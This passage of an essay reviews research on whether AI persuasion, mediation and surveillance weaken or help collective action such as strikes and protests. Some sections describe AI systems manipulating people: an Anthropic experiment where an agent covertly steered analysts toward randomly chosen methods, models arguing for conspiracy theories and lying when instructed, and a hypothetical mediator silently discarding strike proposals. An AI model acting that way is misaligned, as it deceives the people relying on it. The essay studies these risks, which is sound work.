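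Tadepalli also points to campaign advertisements made with AI. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on them, and about 90 per cent of that came from Republicans, who then lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weaker evidence than the reply rates. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The advertisements also have little in common with the conversations that were so persuasive in experiments. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* describes one that showed a Democratic Senate candidate in a dress, singing to a tune from *The Sound of Music*. AI made the pictures, but people on the campaign had presumably chosen the line of attack, and viewers couldn't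 argue back.

### What foreign propagandists have done with AI

Foreign propagandists can use many of the same tools and have fewer scruples about doing so. In 2024 OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations that used its models. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it.

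Those operators had much weaker models than the ones available now. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) takes more recent examples from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to help write the guiding principles of their influence work and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to write articles. DiResta is more reserved than Tadepalli, granting that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns and treating their effect on public opinion as an open question.

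That reserve seems right, because an AI company can see what an operator asks its model to write but usually can't see whether anyone believed it. Threat reports are therefore better evidence of what operators attempt than of whether it works. The funeral may also matter in a way that likes and shares don't measure. Like the processions Chwe describes, a state funeral lets a very large crowd see its own apparent loyalty. It could discourage opposition without persuading anyone that the government is good.

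### Whether surveillance matters more

A government that wants to prevent protests may not need to persuade anyone, because it can identify and punish the people who turn up. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of almost three million government procurement contracts in China with more than 9,000 reported episodes of unrest during the 2010s and in 2020. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their areas.

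It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Officials tend to buy cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make the cameras look useless or even harmful. To get around this, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what officials bought. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology, so the researchers conclude that the technology suppressed unrest.

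In Granovetter's terms, facial-recognition cameras raise people's thresholds by making arrest more likely, especially for the first few people to arrive. The contracts also show that local officials were willing to pay for this kind of control when they felt threatened.

The study didn't measure persuasion, so it doesn't show that surveillance works better. Censors and propagandists were also at work in China throughout the period. And because the data came from reported unrest, part of the apparent decline could reflect less reporting. Still, the study provides evidence that AI helped governments prevent collective action, whereas the evidence on AI texting shows mainly that people don't reply.

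This makes the sceptics' case less reassuring, even if they are right about persuasion. Surveillance and persuasion could also reinforce each other. A government that used surveillance to identify the ten people most likely to start a strike would need to reach only those ten, so the difficulty of getting a million strangers to reply would no longer be an obstacle.

### Reasons to doubt the sceptics

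The tools are new, which is one reason for caution. According to NPR, Convos launched in 2025 and worked with ten campaigns that year. By July 2026 it was roughly halfway to its target of over 100. Campaigns usually need several elections to learn how to use a new medium, so poor results in the first few are weak evidence about how well the tools will work in 2030. But voters also learn, and if texting became less effective because campaigns overused it, the same could happen to AI texting. The early results might then turn out to be the best ones.

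Successful covert influence is also hard to detect. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that chatbot conversations are private, so journalists and watchdogs can't see them as they could a billboard or a television advertisement. The operations that companies catch are probably clumsier on average than the ones they miss. Small effects could therefore go unnoticed, but large ones would not. If a hidden campaign moved a national vote by 10 points, pollsters and local party workers would notice that something strange had happened, even if they couldn't identify the cause.

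Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, argue that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than the persuasiveness of any one message. They cite an operation linked to China whose accounts posted polarising material on both sides of the political spectrum instead of trying to win people over to one side.

The most serious reply is that many people already choose to ask chatbots political questions, so nobody has to win their attention. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He already used it to plan meals and look for work, so it was familiar to him in a way that a stranger sending a campaign text is not.

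It isn't clear how common this is. Research commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm estimated that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. That is small for a country of well over 200 million adults. But Hindustan Times reports that a trade body for political consultants found that at least 38 per cent of voters had received election information from an AI search summary, which people can see without setting out to consult a chatbot.

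Chatbots can affect these voters without anyone intending it. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that, in a test of seven major chatbots, 5.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test, but the researchers said a separate comparison with the ordinary web version gave similar results.

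An experiment by Anthropic suggests that deliberate influence could be strong once people rely on an assistant. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes 50 professional data analysts who worked with an AI agent on advice for a fictional farming cooperative. At four points they chose between two reasonable methods, and a secret coin toss decided which one the agent would promote. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent without its influence. Only 15 per cent mentioned where their arguments had come from.

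The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and the analysts had little reason to care which method won. People care much more about whether to risk their jobs in a strike. Still, the sceptics' argument about scarce attention doesn't apply here, so they would have to rely on people's resistance to changing their existing views.

### Which field results would change minds

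A larger version of the Wisconsin campaign would do little to show whether the conversations change votes. If each conversation moved votes by 10 percentage points and 0.9 per cent of people replied, the average effect on everyone texted would be about 0.09 points. Researchers would need almost 5 million voters in each of two groups to reliably detect an effect that small in a close race.

They could learn more by waiting until people reply before assigning them to groups. If half of 10,000 repliers got an assistant that argued for a candidate and half got one that only explained how to vote, a later survey of all of them could detect a difference of about 3 points. A clear difference would show that AI can persuade voters outside the laboratory too, and Tadepalli would have to rely on the argument that it reaches few people. If there were no difference, even among people willing to talk,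 those who fear AI persuasion should become considerably less worried.

Sceptics should change their view more if a trial found large effects among people who use an assistant by choice. Researchers could ask volunteers to use one of two assistants for several months, without telling them which one favoured one side of a local ballot measure. If the two groups' votes differed by several percentage points, people's limited attention would no longer be a good reason not to worry. If several such trials found no effect, the case for worrying about AI would have to rest much more on automation and surveillance.

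Votes are only a proxy for collective action. A closer test would follow union members from before a strike ballot and record how many colleagues each expected to see on the picket line and who actually joined it.

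## The case that AI will help people organise

Organising takes time and money. Someone has to write the leaflet, translate it, find a hall and settle the argument over what to demand. In a tenants' association or a new union, that person is usually a volunteer with another job, while a ministry or large company pays staff to do the equivalent work. People who expect AI to help organisers think it will narrow this gap, because cheap skilled work is most valuable to those who couldn't afford any before. AI could also reduce the work for the first few people to act, on whom everyone else's participation depends in Granovetter's model of a crowd.

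### Advocacy for people who can't afford it

A landlord who wants to raise rents in a block of flats can hire a lawyer, but the tenants often can't. With a good AI system, they could check their leases, draft an objection and rehearse for the hearing. Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, suggests that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies once AI agents are capable enough. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He proposes that governments give poorer people "agent vouchers", much as they pay for public defenders.

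In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed early experiments on political messages. In one, GPT-4 wrote more persuasively than experts such as political consultants, while in another Claude 3 Opus did no better than ordinary people. They concluded that the models mainly contributed cheap persuasive writing at roughly a human level. This helps a group with no good writers much more than a campaign that already has them. The newer systems that beat professional persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could help such a group even more.

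The landlord can use the same systems, though, and can pay for more of them, so the two sides' gains may cancel out. The tenants would gain more than the landlord only if going from no lawyer to a competent one matters more than going from a good lawyer to a better one. That seems plausible in a tribunal that has to hear both sides, but less so in a contest for public attention, where the richer side can also pay to reach more people and unequal access to the best models could add to its advantage.

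Advocacy may also count for less when it takes little effort. A reader who commented on Krier's essay pointed out that effort can be useful because it shows what a person really wants, and that AI has made tailored job applications so easy to send that matching people to jobs has become harder. Similarly, a council learns much less about how much residents care from 5,000 letters that took ten seconds each than from 5,000 handwritten letters that each took an evening.

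### Finding common ground

Workers who agree that their employer treats them badly can still split over whether to demand higher pay or more staff, and the employer can wait while they argue. The best-known attempt to help with this kind of disagreement is the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

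Each person in a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses those predictions to pick a winner in a simulated election. Each member's vote counts equally, and the voting rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and privately criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write new versions, and the members vote again. A round takes about 15 minutes.

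To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each winning statement, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine did modestly better than amateur mediators, and its bigger advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

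Group members also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other grew by about 8 percentage points, but it didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than whether the mediator is an AI.

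In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the system in three weekly online sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

#### Who runs the mediator

A dishonest mediator could steer a group without lying. Suppose a company provides the system that its own workers use to agree on their demands. The system might draft sixteen statements, three of which mention a strike, and discard those three before anyone sees them. The workers would then vote honestly on the other thirteen and might be pleased with the result.

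Tessler and colleagues looked for accidental bias and found no sign that slanted statements were shifting people's views. Revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more than proportional weight. But they tested a mediator built to be fair, so their results provide little evidence about one built to favour somebody.

Some critics think that even an honest mediator pursues the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimise contains a view of what deliberation is for, and with Oleart she argues that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of public life. The last point matters most for a protest movement, which may need a demand that some people dislike, because a statement everyone can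 accept may be too mild to worry an employer.

#### Agreeing on a text and acting on it

Support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77 to 85 per cent in the online assembly, but participants could express that support without giving up anything, such as a day's pay. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up led by Tessler, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. Common ground of this kind may be enough to write a petition, but experiments on whether AI can get people to sign one come closer to testing collective action.

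Still, a shared statement can create common knowledge within the group, unlike a private chat with a persuasive bot. It is less clear whether people trust one another afterwards. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation may give people less chance to build relationships than meeting in person. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support this human side of deliberation. Personal ties seem to have been a large part of why people joined the protests in Leipzig.

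The follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, considers where such systems could fit, from online discussions to formal policymaking, but notes that researchers have done relatively little to test AI tools for deliberation. The original system saves the mediator's time, but participants still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to solve this problem by letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would make it much easier to include thousands of people, but they might feel even less bound by a statement they didn't help write.

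### Correcting false beliefs

People with a common interest may also fail to organise because they are wrong about each other. Summerfield and colleagues cite research in which US Republicans thought that 32 per cent of Democrats were LGBTQ, when the real figure was 6 per cent. Democrats thought that 38 per cent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when the real figure was 2 per cent. A Democrat who thinks many Republicans are rich has little reason to seek allies among them in a campaign over wages.

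The strongest evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked believers to describe a theory in their own words and give their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024). These arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later.

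In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted that September cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show the 20 per cent reduction. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks fairly solid, although most participants still believed their theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

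AI can also help while a rumour is still new. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation of about seven minutes lowered belief by around 7 points out of 100, at least five times as much as a fact sheet did. The researchers say the hard part is getting people to talk to the chatbot, which is also the sceptics' point about attention. Short articles avoid some of that difficulty. WashU (2026) reports that short AI-written warnings about election rumours lowered belief in the rumours by 0.55 points on a 10-point scale, and by less a week later.

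#### The same skill in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also spread false beliefs. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told the AI to argue either for or against it. The AI was free to lie in all but one experiment.

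| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory (0–100 scale) | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – |

Most of the models could raise or lower people's belief in the theory about equally well. GPT-5.2 was the exception because it usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it. When the researchers corrected the falsehoods straight after the conversation, belief fell below its starting level. Outside an experiment, though, someone could make that correction only if they knew the conversation had taken place.

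In the last experiment, which used the four newest models, people also wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would publicly support it by about 24 percentage points. Arguing for it had a much weaker effect on what people would post, even with the three models that had raised private belief. People judge what others think partly from what they say in public, so an AI campaign of lies might persuade many people privately without creating the impression of a popular movement.

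But correcting false beliefs won't always help people organise. In one conversation, a participant came to believe almost completely that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people, and wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power". This false belief gave them a reason to act. Some accusations against the powerful are true, and a government could instruct a chatbot to talk people out of those. The instruction to be accurate is only a partial safeguard, because the researchers found that a model could mislead people with selectively chosen true statements.

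### Organising and bargaining at lower cost

AI can help organisers with mundane tasks. In a warehouse where workers speak six languages, it can translate a strike notice into all six within a minute and answer workers' questions about it overnight. The employer has less to gain from this because it can already pay translators.

AI agents could also collect conditional promises. In Granovetter's second crowd, where only one person rioted, all 100 would have been willing to riot together, because nobody needed more than 99 others to join. An agent that privately asked each person how many others they would need could discover this and tell everyone, without having to change anyone's views or threshold.

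Ordinary software already lets people commit to something on the condition that enough others do too. Crowdfunding sites, for example, take money only once enough people have pledged. AI would make it easier to ask people to commit and to negotiate what they promise. But a website can't enforce a promise to strike the way it can collect a pledged payment, and people may break their promise when the police arrive. The list of promises would also show the authorities who was prepared to go first.

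Krier applies a similar idea to bargaining. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Suppose a factory's extra emissions would do $100 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $1 million in total, and earn the factory $600,000. The residents have good reason to stop it, but if joining a campaign costs each of them $150 in time and effort, nobody will join. If their AI agents can form a coalition for a few cents each, the factory has to deal with all of them together.

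Krier imagines each person's agent privately entering the lowest payment its owner would accept, and software combining these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He thinks this would keep people honest, because exaggerating risks making the deal fail and everyone gets the same price anyway. But the person whose figure sets the price could gain by exaggerating a little. He also suggests charging people who repeatedly make inflated demands.

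The argument assumes that the agents work for the residents. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK research agency ARIA, likewise envisages agents as people's "faithful representatives". Krier expects competition to keep agents working for residents, since people can leave a provider whose agent serves someone else. But people can only leave if they notice, and a resident may never learn that an agent settled for $80 when it could have got $120. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that firms will design the agents and make money from them, and says that much depends on whether an agent can work across platforms or only within one.

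In Krier's scheme, even a loyal agent would obey the law first, then its provider's rules, and only then its user. That order seems sensible when the user wants help with fraud, but less reassuring when a government has banned strikes, because the agent would have to refuse to organise one.

The residents also need something to bargain with. If the law lets the factory pollute freely, they have to pay it to stop. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because he needs the money now. Krier leaves it to democratic politics to set these starting rights and to the state to enforce contracts. This arrangement could work well against a company in a country with independent courts.

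It works much less well against the state. Krier acknowledges what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem problem: rulers can't credibly promise not to misuse their power later, because nobody above them can enforce the deal. He hopes that public records and automated audits would give rulers more to lose by breaking a promise. But an audit can only reveal that the government has cheated its citizens. They would still have to punish it, which they could do only by striking, protesting or voting together.

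## How persuasive AI is in experiments, and how long the effect lasts

AI could weaken a strike or protest by persuading people not to join. How worrying this is depends on how much a conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions, and on whether the change lasts until the strike or protest. In the most demanding experiments, AI moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, more than any group of human experts did. Five to ten months later, only about 2 points of that change remained.

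### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive chat, participants' ratings shifted by an average of 9.4 points.

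Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 3 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model, which moved readers by 6.1 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for conversation in two American studies. A 3-point difference is easy to miss in a smaller experiment, so the two results may not conflict.

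Both groups of researchers also tested tailored messages, and neither found a large benefit. Many people fear these messages most because a campaign could use personal data to find the arguments most likely to sway each voter. Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages weren't clearly better than a generic one. In the larger study, the researchers sometimes gave the models a person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

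Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive by training a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. It raised the effect of the big commercial models by only about 0.6 points on average.

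The models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. They moved people by 8.3 points when told simply to "Be as persuasive as you can" and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. They did worse than with the simple instruction when told to appeal to people's moral values or to use deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them.

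Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to find the most persuasive combination of AI model, training and instructions among the conditions in their experiments. They estimated that a chatbot with this combination would move people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. These estimates are probably a reasonable guide to what a determined campaign could have achieved in 2025, if it could get people to talk with the chatbot.

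### The cost in accuracy

The models that persuaded best also made the most factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. Across all conversations, about four in five claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive settings overall, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

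The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. In one test, the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up. It made more false claims than it did under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, made the same point to Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The models may make errors because they have to produce so many facts. A model that needs 25 facts about rail fares will run out of good ones.

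A false case is different: GPT-4o lost most of its power to promote conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues held it to accurate arguments.

### Elections in three countries

Most of the 707 issues were policies, on which many people have no firm view. Opinions of candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which Hause Lin and colleagues had AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model over about six minutes. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100.

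Other accounts of the same experiments give a figure of nearly 4 points. This is the effect on likely Trump voters, whom the pro-Harris AI moved 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). People who already supported the candidate the AI argued for had less room to move, so they lowered the overall average.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News reports that in all three countries, the chatbots moved people towards the candidate they liked less. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts.

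The effect was much larger, reaching double figures, in Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding about human campaigns and ballot measures.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and this could bias the results in either direction. The warning may have put some people on their guard, but people who are paid to take part may also listen more patiently than voters at home would.

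### AI against debaters and canvassers

To find out whether a chatbot is not just persuasive but more persuasive than a person, researchers need to give both the same task in the same medium. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots with a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate. Any difference in persuasiveness could be because only the chatbots could reply to participants.

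The later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, removed this difference by having people and AI use the same text chat. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, these people discussed one of ten UK policies with either a human or a current AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told which. A control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

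The human persuaders included elite debaters and professional canvassers, who had strong incentives to do well. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour. The best performers in every group except the random members of the public could win up to £1,000.

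| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers found no individual who was as persuasive as the AI. The best, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's. The AI's lead was largest among people who began by disagreeing. It was 8.7 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions, and 3.7 for people three-quarters of the way up. A movement's opponents would be most interested in persuading people who disagree with them.

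Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50 per cent more factual claims. They may also have become about 1 point more persuasive, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Measured within each experiment, AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after.

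The coached debaters matched the AI when the researchers made its replies slower and shorter. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the AI had to wait about 92 seconds and write about as much as a debater would. The estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was then zero, give or take 1.7 points.

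The AI was more persuasive than the best human experts the researchers could recruit. Sentence for sentence, it seems to have been about as good as a well-prepared champion debater, and it won because it could produce five times as many sentences without making anyone wait.

### Why the number of claims seems to matter

Hackenburg and colleagues think that writing faster and at greater length helped the AI persuade people because it let the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans more or less disappeared.

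The number of accurate claims explained less of the variation, 75 per cent. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from wrong claims as from right ones.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that claims cause the persuasion. There were only thirteen groups, and they differed in many other ways. The slowed-down AI also had to be briefer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of saying less. The researchers didn't set the number of claims directly while holding everything else constant. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and it helped explain why some humans were more persuasive than others.

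A longer list of claims could be more persuasive for several reasons. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. Or people might not weigh the claims at all and take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If one argument is what moves people, a union trying to resist could answer that argument, provided it knew which one it was. If people are responding to the length of the list, answering one claim out of 37 would hardly help, and the union might do better to produce a long list of its own.

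### Giving money

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers told it to explain what each donation would achieve.

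The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

Donating is a real action, but it was a very easy one here. The researchers had given participants the money a few minutes earlier, the participants, who were recruited through the website Prolific, didn't risk punishment for giving to Save the Children, and the value of each gift didn't depend on what anyone else did. Strikers, by contrast, give up their own wages, can face punishment, and need others to join them. Hackenburg and colleagues also note earlier evidence that AI's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on political actions such as signing a petition.

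### What was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. In the three experiments on policies, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the original conversation. The table covers only these people's conversations, so the immediate effects differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | Range of uncertainty (95%) |
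|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | – | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.4 |

About six-sevenths of AI's effect had disappeared, and any remaining human effect was too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

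The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up (published a plan for it in advance), but they analysed it the same way as the original experiments. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return for it as people who had talked to a human, so differences in who returned probably don't explain the result.

Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that a larger share of the effect remained. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' experiments. If the effect kept fading at that rate, losing 60 per cent of what was left every month, a 12.9-point effect would fall to about 0.13 points after five months. The actual figure was 1.9 points, so the effect probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly. However, this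 comparison involves different models and issues, and the 1.9-point estimate is uncertain.

Costello and colleagues measured a more durable effect on conspiracy beliefs, which lasted at least two months. This may be because a person who learns why their evidence for a theory is bad can't easily trust that evidence again, whereas someone who hears 37 facts about a transport policy forgets most of them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

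The small effect that lasted for months suggests that the large immediate effect was not just participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. If it had been, there would be little reason for any of it to last that long.

### What the effect adds up to across a population

If AI reaches 10 per cent of a population and the lasting effect is 1.9 points, average opinion moves by 0.10 × 1.9 = 0.19 points. Given the uncertainty in the 1.9, the shift could be from 0.04 to 0.33 points. At the 1 per cent reply rate that campaign texts usually get, the shift would be about 0.02 points, which no opinion poll could detect.

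| Share of people reached | Average shift straight away (12.9 points each) | Average shift months later (1.9 points each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 6.45 | 0.95 |

These are points on a scale of agreement, so a shift of 0.19 points doesn't mean that 0.19 per cent of people change sides. Most of those who move will still be on the same side as before. The calculation assumes that the people reached don't go on to persuade others, nobody argues back, and they respond as the paid participants did.

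For coordination, the immediate effect (middle column) may often matter more than the later effect (last column). Suppose an employer's chatbot talks to a tenth of the workforce on the evening before a strike ballot that would otherwise pass with 51 per cent. If a shift of 1.29 points in agreement lowered the yes vote by the same amount, which it might not, the ballot would fail with 49.7 per cent. The union would still have lost the ballot even if most of the workers went back to their old opinions by the following summer.

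The last column shows the kind of change a government would need if it wanted people to stop valuing strikes altogether. Based on these figures, a single conversation would produce almost none.

### Repeated conversations

Most people who use AI talk to it more than once, however. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day for three years has about a thousand conversations with it. Even if few of them touch on politics, those few could be more political discussion than the person has with anyone outside their family.

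A simple calculation shows how much could depend on this. Suppose that a person has one persuasive conversation a month, that each would move them by 12.9 points if it were the first, and that 40 per cent of any effect survives to the next month. If the effects add up fully, then the effect E after each conversation is

E(n) = 12.9 + 0.4 × E(n − 1),

which climbs towards 12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points and never falls below 8.6 between conversations once it gets there. If each new conversation only restores the original effect, the person swings between 12.9 points and about 5 points for as long as the conversations continue. Either would be far more than the 1.9 points that remain after one conversation.

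But the effect could also weaken over time. People might get bored with the arguments, notice that the assistant always takes the same side, or switch to another assistant. They would also hear from friends, newspapers and rival assistants.

No experiment shows whether repeated conversations about the same issue would renew the effect or gradually stop working. Many participants in the expert study had several conversations, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different policy. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the topics to study next. I think it would be a mistake to be confident in either outcome, because the difference between them is larger than the difference in persuasiveness between AI and a champion debater.

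### How far the results carry over

Tadepalli's objection about "easy-mode persuasion" applies here, because the participants were paid volunteers. In the expert study, a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to discuss policy with a stranger. Still, AI's lead held across nearly all the subgroups the researchers examined, including different ages and political views, so it doesn't seem to depend on one unusual kind of participant.

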